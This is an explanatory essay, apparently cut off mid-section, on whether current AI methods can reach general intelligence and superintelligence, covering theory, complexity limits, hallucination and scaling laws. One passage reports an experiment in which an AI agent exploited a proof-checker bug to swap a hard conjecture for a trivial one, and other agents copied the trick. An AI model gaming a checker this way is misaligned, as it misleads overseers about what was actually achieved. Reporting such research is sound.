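# Whether current AI methods can reach general superintelligence, and what new ideas may be needed

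## What current methods are and what they are expected to achieve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be more capable than large organisations of human experts in almost every field. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build AGI in the next decade, using the same family of methods. They train a very large neural network on human text, train it further by trial and error, and then give it time to reason and software tools to use.

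Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some expect larger versions of the same systems to reach AGI and then superintelligence. Others think the systems need additions, such as better memory, and still others think some part of intelligence depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms. "Current methods" covered much less in 2022 than in 2026, and someone who says that "AI" plays chess, predicts protein shapes and writes essays may be referring to three unrelated programs.

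### The recipe, part by part

The core of a current AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nearly all current systems use a 2017 design called the transformer, which takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for each position, how much each earlier token matters for what comes next.

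Pretraining sets the network's weights. Developers feed it passages from a very large collection of text, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the loss (the measure of error) is −log *p*, about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next line of a proof or a chemistry textbook takes some grasp of the content, so the network acquires much knowledge that nobody programmed into it.

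A pretrained network only continues text. To make it an assistant, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and on human ratings of its answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL) to train it on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution in advance, so the model can find methods that were not in its training text.

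The reward is only as reliable as the checker, though. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents protested and tried to warn the organisers. Training with the same checker would have rewarded the trick.

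When training ends, developers freeze the weights. A deployed model can use whatever its current input contains (in-context learning), but its weights do not change as it works. Developers can still give it more test-time compute, meaning computation that the model spends while answering. The model may write out long reasoning before answering, or make many attempts in parallel. Parallel attempts help most where a checker can identify a correct answer. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, or 92% for fifty tries. In practice, one model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts, so the gain is usually smaller, and without a checker somebody still has to find the right answer among the fifty.

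The last part of the recipe is ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or search the web, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop can continue for hours, with stored notes to make up for the input's limited length. A scaffold can also run several copies of the model, with one assigning work to the others. Genewein and colleagues point out that the specialists in such teams are often the same general model with different instructions, and that the gain often comes more from working in parallel than from a real division of skills.

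Many of these methods are recent. At the end of 2022, the standard product was a pretrained transformer refined with fine-tuning and human ratings. Models that call tools became a separate research topic in 2023, and long reasoning trained by RL reached the public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. According to Genewein and colleagues, by 2026 the later training stages had begun to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more.

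Older conclusions about "language models" therefore need care when applied to current systems. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, concluded that incrementally improving such models was not a viable way to reach human-level AGI with any realisable amount of compute. The paper was about ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models of mid-2023. Whether later progress counts against its conclusion depends on whether RL-trained reasoning was an incremental improvement or something more. Goertzel attributed many of the models' weaknesses to their basic cognitive architecture, and the transformer at their core has changed less than the other parts of the method.

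### What advanced AI is supposed to do

The abilities that people attribute to advanced AI make different demands on this recipe. Being able to do any office job requires broad skills and reliability over weeks of work. Original science requires new concepts as well as new answers. Learning a new job requires gaining lasting skill from little practice, which models with frozen weights don't do. Long-range strategy is hard to train with RL, because the reward comes years later and the same situation never recurs. Improving AI itself looks more promising, since an experiment on a model produces a numerical score, but each experiment takes compute and time.

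People and AI models can need very different amounts of practice to learn a physical task. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer, compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence, with the robotaxi company Waymo's driving model, which has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. The Waymo model still cannot write an article, and a language model does not become able to drive by reading every book on driving.

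Genewein and colleagues require AGI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, a standard that largely excludes physical work. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first system to meet this standard will be superhuman at many tasks. Some readers also misunderstand the word "general". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Response to Blake Richards*, takes it to mean "not specific", as in a remark about a city's weather in general, rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. On this reading, an AGI may fail at some things, as people do.

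Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform this group, perhaps while working ten times faster. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because a group with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as better. One superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system at expert level on everything, but no higher, would fall between the two definitions.

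### A technique for each task, or one for all

Suppose that for every ability on the list, some known technique could reach it. It would not follow that a single technique could reach them all, which is a much stronger claim, just as every lock in a building may have a key without there being a master key.

Chess engines play chess well, AlphaFold predicts protein structures well, and language models write essays well. The weak claim, that each task has some technique that handles it, therefore holds for these three tasks. A chess engine outputs only moves and evaluations, and AlphaFold outputs only structures, so neither is a candidate for a single technique that handles every task. A language model is a candidate because it can express moves, atomic coordinates and essays as text.

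A general system could cover the list in several ways, however, which support different conclusions. If it produced excellent moves and structures from its own weights, that would be direct evidence for the strong claim. If it recognises a chess position and calls an engine, it is only choosing the tool, and the method works only where somebody has already built one. If it writes and trains a new chess program, it is not limited to existing tools, but its success depends on how good it is at research.

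The word "technique" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a learning procedure or a system trained with that procedure. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, used one learning procedure to reach superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, but separate training for each game produced three systems. Each training run also needed a perfect simulator and an unambiguous score, which most jobs lack.

The weak claim also does not cover work that combines abilities. Someone running a drug project reads papers, predicts how molecules will behave, deals with regulators and revises the plan for years. Having a technique for each of these tasks is enough to do the whole job only if something coordinates them.

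Some people deny even the weak claim. Roitblat (2025) argues that no computational method is available for certain kinds of problem, including "insight problems", and that current models succeed because people do most of the work beforehand by supplying well-structured problems, architectures and training data. If open conjectures count as insight problems, that example now looks doubtful, because the 2026 AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include proofs on the forced Navier–Stokes equations and of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Those proofs don't count against his point that people supply the problems, since people had stated both questions.

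### Many services, or one prosaic system

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that if the weak claim is true, it matters little whether the strong one is too. In Drexler's model, general intelligence is a property of a whole collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task. A fully general learning algorithm would make any particular competence possible but would not guarantee it, because time, information and computing resources are finite. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

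Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together and services as tiles that cover regions of it. The picture is also an engineering proposal. A network would turn each request into a vector, or list of numbers, and the system would look up the service with the nearest vector. Algorithms of the time could already find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. If a request fell into a gap between tiles, a service that is slower and uses more resources would train a new system for it. Automated AI research would handle the gaps that routine training could not fill. The collection counts as general because its services include developing new services.

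Rohin Shah (2019) raised what became the main objection to this view in a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*. In computer vision and then in language, one network trained end to end had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. Shah agreed that services would come first but expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Later developments partly support both Shah and Drexler. A single language model now translates, programs and answers legal questions, as Shah's argument predicts, and Drexler has since granted that language models significantly weaken, though do not defeat, the case against putting many functions in one system. But Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* observes that systems of many components have become dominant and their orchestration central. These systems resemble the collection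 of services Drexler described, though most of the services are the same general model under different instructions, which is closer to Shah's view.

Drexler's proposal faces a harder problem with the service that develops new services. In the discussion of Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked how one would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little data to train on, and past cases may not resemble the new one. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but a world that had one would no longer need most of the narrow services. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also questions this part of the proposal, arguing that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe one way it could fall short. Self-improvement may stall or degenerate unless methods for evaluating general ability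 improve as quickly as the systems do, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond the human level. Drexler's collection of services can fill a gap only where a person or a system can tell a good service from a bad one.

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different possibility, "prosaic" AGI, which can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would learn many details about designing and training large models, but nothing that changed their understanding of the mind. Christiano put the chance of building such a system at more than 10%, because no convincing argument ruled it out and because learning algorithms with enough data and compute had done surprisingly well against methods that require an understanding of how to think. He thought researchers could already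 write code that might produce superhuman behaviour if run at a large enough scale and adjusted enough.

An obvious objection is that current methods lack something that adjusting them will not supply. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes holds that human brains use particular algorithmic tricks, that future AGIs will use the same ones, and that this "brain-like AGI" is a kind of machine learning nobody has invented yet. This is a serious alternative, but it does not show that prosaic AGI is impossible. Even if the brain's tricks are sufficient, another method might reach the same abilities, perhaps with far more data. Christiano's argument establishes the possibility of prosaic AGI but gives little indication of the resources it would require.

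### Where an extension ends and a new paradigm begins

There are three main views on whether current methods are enough. The first is that they only need to be scaled up: larger models, more RL and more test-time compute. *Transformer* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but also reports that prominent researchers consider it a dead end. Among them is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who denies that scaling language models alone will lead to human-level AI. The second view is that current methods need extensions that keep the core, such as a better memory or a new training stage. The third is that a new paradigm is needed, which would replace the core with a different architecture or learning rule.

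Genewein and colleagues take a position near the middle. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach, including RL and tools, is insufficient for human-level AGI, but they cite no poll to support this. They say it lacks much longer or unlimited working context, continual learning (lasting gains in skill after deployment) and robust decisions in interactive environments. Large groups are already working on all three with frontier-scale models, so the current approach may develop into AGI fairly smoothly, more by adding components than by replacing them.

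They also name problems that might force a deeper change because they arise from training on a fixed set of data. Such data doesn't mark how uncertain each statement is, which encourages models to make things up. A record of other people's actions also leaves out part of what a learner needs to act well itself. Another possible problem is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw observation. They think it highly improbable that a model trained on an equally vast amount of text from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. That is a thought experiment, and a society of people confined to the same texts would not have got there quickly either. Most of these problems have eased with each generation of models, without a change of paradigm.

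The answer may also differ between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI needs several extensions to current methods and developers find them, scaling could then be enough to reach superintelligence, even though it was not enough to reach AGI, provided there is enough money, chips and energy. Genewein and colleagues think it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would together amount to superintelligence, even if no single one rose above human level.

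All of this assumes that one can tell an extension of current methods from a new paradigm, but the same development can count as an extension under one test and a new paradigm under another. Genewein and colleagues describe paradigm shifts as dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures. In practice, they count a topic as an evolution of the current paradigm if a large research community already works on it with frontier-scale models. Christiano asks whether a system needs a new insight into intelligence.

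| Development | Does it keep the core? | Do large groups already work on it? | Does it need a new insight into intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory that retrieves stored text | Yes: extension | Yes: extension | No: prosaic |
| Mamba, an architecture whose cost grows only in proportion to input length, in place of the transformer | No: new paradigm | Yes: extension | Probably not: prosaic |
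| Continual learning through changes to the weights | Only if the learning rule stays the same | Yes: extension | Disputed |
| A brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has invented | No: new paradigm | No: new paradigm | Probably yes |

World models are learned representations that predict how a situation will change. A single chapter of *From AGI to ASI* lists "explicit" world models among the possible paradigm shifts and "internal" ones among the evolutions. The transformer would have counted as a new paradigm in 2017 if judged by its architecture, but as prosaic by Christiano's test.

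A promising idea attracts large teams long before it yields AGI. If we classify ideas by how many researchers work on them, then by the time AGI arrives its ingredients will probably all look like evolutions of the current paradigm, and "extensions suffice" will be true almost by definition. Testing whether the core has changed avoids this problem, because a replacement for the transformer or for gradient descent still counts as a replacement however many people adopt it. But that test can make a routine engineering change look momentous. To judge how far off AGI is, it is more useful to ask, for each missing ability, whether a working method exists today that improves with more compute, or whether somebody still has to think of one.

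## What mathematical theory says about the limits of current methods

Researchers can prove some limits on AI without building or testing a system, because a learning algorithm is a mathematical object. They can also work out what an algorithm would achieve with unlimited computation, which gives a standard for judging algorithms that run on real computers.

### An ideal learner that nobody can run

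In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict how a sequence continues. Take every computer program that could have produced the data so far, give shorter programs more weight, and let the programs vote on what comes next. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives an equivalent description. Feed coin flips, as zeros and ones, into a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The probability *M*(*x*) of a string *x* is the chance that the output starts with *x*. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, so

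*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>

where the sum covers every program whose output starts with *x*. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. After a long run of 010101, the likeliest prediction is therefore more of the same, since a program that alternates for a while and then does something else has to spell out the exception.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, extends this from predicting to acting. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It does not know its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing the observations and rewards, weighted as before. At step *k* of a task that ends at step *m*, it chooses

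*a*<sub>k</sub> = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*<sub>k</sub> + … + *r*<sub>m</sub>) · Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

The last sum covers every program *q* that would output exactly these observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and it gives the weight of that sequence. The bracket contains the total reward. Each Σ before the bracket averages over what the environment might do next, and each max selects the best action at that point. The formula has no separate term for exploration, but the agent explores whenever the information is likely to raise its later reward.

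According to Genewein, Hutter and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A specialised agent can still beat it in a particular environment. The guarantee also depends on which universal computer is used to measure simplicity by program length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an unlucky choice, the "dogmatic prior", which gives the agent a strong initial belief that any departure from some fixed behaviour will bring zero reward forever. The agent may then never try anything else, and so never discover that the belief is wrong.

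No computer can run AIXI, because evaluating its sums requires knowing which programs will ever produce the right output. No general procedure can determine this, since some programs run forever. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) outlines a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed time. But even at 100 bits, about the size of twelve typed characters, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible programs. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need some 40,000 years, and each further bit doubles the time. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems,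 including chess. Progress has come from ways to search less, such as learned estimates of how good a position is.

AIXI is still related to current methods. The pretraining loss on a token, −log *p*, is also the number of bits that an ideal compressor needs to store it (using a base-2 logarithm). A network with a lower loss is a better compressor of text, and Solomonoff's predictor is the theoretical limit of such compression. Genewein and colleagues conclude that pretraining can count as an approximation of universal prediction under limited resources, and that adding planning would supply the rest of AIXI, but they call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI answers the objection that no single learning procedure could cover every task, but only for a learner with unlimited computation. How much computation a real network would need to approach AIXI's performance can't be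 determined from the theory.

### What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

AIXI has no limit on how long it can compute before each action, whereas a transformer passes once through a fixed number of layers for each token, however hard the question is. Complexity theorists compare this with TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a bounded number of layers and a width that grows at most as a fixed power of the input length (*Let Me Think!*, 2025). These circuits are built from threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. TC<sup>0</sup> includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but it is small compared with what ordinary computers can do. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results on transformers that don't write out intermediate steps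 place them inside TC<sup>0</sup>.

Tracking shuffled objects is a task where this limit matters. If five cups start in the order ABCDE, swapping the first two gives BACDE, then moving the last cup to the front gives EBACD, and reversing the row gives DCABE. Switching the order of the first two instructions gives DCBEA instead, so counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough to determine the final order.

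A model that writes out its steps can record the order of the cups after each instruction. There are only 120 possible orders, and each new one depends only on the previous order and the next instruction, so every step is a small lookup. A list of *n* instructions takes *n* steps.

If the model writes nothing down, it has to combine the whole list inside its layers. It can do much of this in parallel by merging neighbouring instructions into one, then merging the results, and so on. A list of 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds of merging, and a list of a million takes twenty. Because the number of layers is fixed, every transformer using this method fails beyond some length. Shortcuts exist for four objects or fewer, but David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem with five is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, a class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth grows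 with the logarithm of the input length. If NC<sup>1</sup> is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>, as complexity theorists generally assume, no method lets a transformer of fixed depth handle lists of every length in one pass.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "efficiently". In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes down each change to the machine's state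 and tape, and looks back through its output to find the symbol at the current position. If the number of steps grows only in proportion to the input length, the transformer can compute every function that takes linear time, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time. With no limit on steps, it can simulate any Turing machine.

Many proofs of what transformers cannot do therefore apply only to a single pass, not to models with test-time compute. But the positive result shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them. It also assumes that the model makes no errors. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and does not check its work will complete 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

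### A proof that human-like AI is intractable, and a reply

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim: building a human-like system by learning from data is intractable whatever the architecture. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample pairs of a situation *s* and something a human might do in it. In each situation, some set *B*<sub>s</sub> of all possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than *K* bits, such that

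Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of a situation's description and ε(*n*) is a margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time and the program has to do only slightly better.

The other conditions also make the problem easier than it is in practice. The data contain no errors or bias, the engineer may use any present or future learning method, and a program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist. The method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding one. If the problem is intractable under these conditions, the paper argues, the real one must be at least as hard.

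The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data pair strings of bits with yes-or-no labels, and it is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, although the two cases look easy to tell apart. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could run it on the Perfect-vs-Chance data several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best. If that program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Perfect-vs-Chance would then be tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such learning method can exist.

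Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that does not match human behaviour even approximately and appears human-like only because people do not test it rigorously enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument changes the problem partway through. The argument starts with data about human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that succeeds on any data that a computer can sample efficiently, including data with no connection to people. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learner can use that structure. Somebody's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof establishes that no efficient method learns everything, which was already well known.

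Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same argument still goes through, so it would rule out learning to classify those photographs, which neural networks did years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

A repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because of their structure. Another possible repair would rely on hard cases within human behaviour, such as people carrying out complicated algorithms. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and if the data include their written steps, the learning problem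 may become much easier. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning from human data is tractable, so the question remains open.

The objection succeeds. The theorem also has less bearing on AGI than the paper suggests, because it concerns matching what people do. A system that wrote correct programs in a style no human uses would imitate programmers badly but still be useful for most of the purposes people have in mind.

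### Which hardness assumptions still hold

Hirahara proved an NP-hardness result. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Calling such a problem intractable assumes that some problems in NP can't be solved by any efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices. This assumption is closely related to the conjecture that P and NP differ. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (December 2026) confirms that the conjecture is still open.

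In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), with an AI-generated proof that a computer checked. Anthropic released a proof of its own. ETH held that solving 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for *n* variables and some constant *c* > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows like *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. The factor multiplying *n* shrinks very slowly, and at a million variables it is still about 0.97 (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant that the formula does not specify).

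Van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not depend on ETH. But they also say that the resources needed for human-level situations would be "astronomical", and NP-hardness alone does not establish that. If the usual conjecture is true, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but not ones that are only moderately slower. ETH was the standard reason to expect exponential running time. Experts had disagreed about it. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis, recalls being surprised, while Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic, felt vindicated.

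The result about shuffled cups assumes instead that NC<sup>1</sup> is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>, so the refutation of ETH does not affect it. A result that Williams and Or Zamir noticed in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication does not affect it either. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, that result shows that checking a list for duplicates takes a number of logic gates that grows slightly faster than the list. Earlier bounds on comparable problems were only linear for general circuits. Separating NC<sup>1</sup> from TC<sup>0</sup> would take a far larger bound, beyond every polynomial, although for a more restricted kind of circuit.

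### Errors from the data and errors from the grading

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", which means that they produce plausible but false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace some of these errors to the statistics of pretraining, with an argument that needs no unproved conjecture. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random false ones, and use the pretrained model as a judge, by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output then satisfies

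error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: how far the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements is from their true frequency. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

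Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many others never appeared. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts facts that appear only once with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not cause unavoidable errors.

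Other errors come from a poor model, and a different architecture or written reasoning steps can fix them. A program that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot determine whether "out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", and gets half of such cases wrong. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Neither fix supplies a birthday that was never in the data. The argument does not assume a transformer or next-word prediction, so a new paradigm that fits the same data equally well would have the same problem.

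However, the bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can change their behaviour. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer. They argue that hallucinations persist because of how models are graded. When a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores better by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

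Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model scores higher by abstaining, which earns zero. This requires a model that can estimate how likely its answers are to be right and benchmark makers who are willing to change their scoring, but no new theory of intelligence.

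None of this limits discovery. *Innovation* (2026) says that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, did not include a notion of truth and defined a fact as anything that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a correct new theorem from a model trained on Wikipedia would have counted as a hallucination.

### Imitating an expert who knew more

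Pretraining on human text is largely training on records of what people did. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong, using an example with two boxes.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens that box, but the recordings do not show what the expert was told. The model works well as a predictor. It predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

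When the model itself has to choose, it picks a box at random, say box 1, because each box was equally likely in the data. If it treats this choice like the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in box 1 and predicts success with certainty, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own guess as evidence about the world. A chatbot can make the same mistake when it invents a detail and then builds on it as if an informed person had supplied it.

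The remedy comes from the theory of causation. In the model's calculations, the expert's action is evidence about the hidden fact, since the fact caused the action. The model's own action has no such cause, so it must count as an intervention, written do(*a*), that leaves beliefs about the hidden fact unchanged:

*P*(prize | *a*) = 1, but *P*(prize | do(*a*)) = ½

The agent can still learn from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a system to make this distinction if it uses different error signals for actions and observations. The difficulty largely disappears when the record includes what the expert knew, as a textbook solution often does. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by treating actions as the agent's choices and learning from their results. The argument therefore counts against relying on imitation alone, and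 developers of current systems no longer do that.

### From the worst case to a trained system

If a problem is NP-hard, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of it (if the usual conjectures are true), but particular instances may still be easy. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is NP-hard. In 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and according to Eurasia Review, researchers proved in 2004 that no shorter one exists. The work took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, far less than trying every route. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a superintelligence would be subject to complexity limits but could often find good approximate solutions with much less computation than the worst case requires.

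The transformer results also concern inputs of unlimited length. They show that a fixed-depth model must eventually fail at tracking cups, but not whether it fails at 20 instructions or 20,000, and a larger model may handle every list that anyone gives it. A theorem that predicted the failure point would have to describe the actual weights and the actual data, and nobody has a mathematical description of either that is simple enough to reason about.

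A limit supports the case for a new paradigm only if it applies to current methods but not to the alternative. The incomputability of AIXI applies to every machine, and so does NP-hardness. Facts that appear only once in the training records are a problem for any system that learns from the same records. Of the limits described here, the most specific to transformers is the limit on what they can compute in a single pass, and for years models have used more than one pass by writing out their steps.

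## What trends in compute, data and training predict

Nobody can derive a real network's performance from a description of its weights and data, so developers measure how performance changes as models grow, and extrapolate. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to these measurements, that relates a model's error to its number of weights, its training data and its compute (counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations).

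### Scaling laws for pretraining

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made such formulas standard with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that each tenfold increase in compute lowered the pretraining loss by about 11%, if developers divided the compute well between model size and data. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They recommended using most additional compute to train larger models and relatively little to train on more data.

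In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *L* is the average loss per token, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size. *A* sets how large this loss is, and *a* how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. *B* and *b* do the same for limited data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can work out the best *N* and *D*. As compute increased, the best *N* and *D* grew at about the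 same rate, with some 20 tokens per weight. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and was trained with about as much compute but on far less text.

The advice survived, but the fitted constants did not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. They obtained *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *a* = 0.348, *B* = 2085 and *b* = 0.366. With these values, the formula gives the following losses for Chinchilla and for two larger models:

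| | Chinchilla | Size and data × 10 | Size and data × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Loss from limited size | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Total loss, including *E* | 1.974 | 1.886 | 1.848 |

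Making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times more data takes a hundred times more compute and lowers the loss by 0.088, or 4.4%. (The original constants would have given 6.3%.) The next hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.039.

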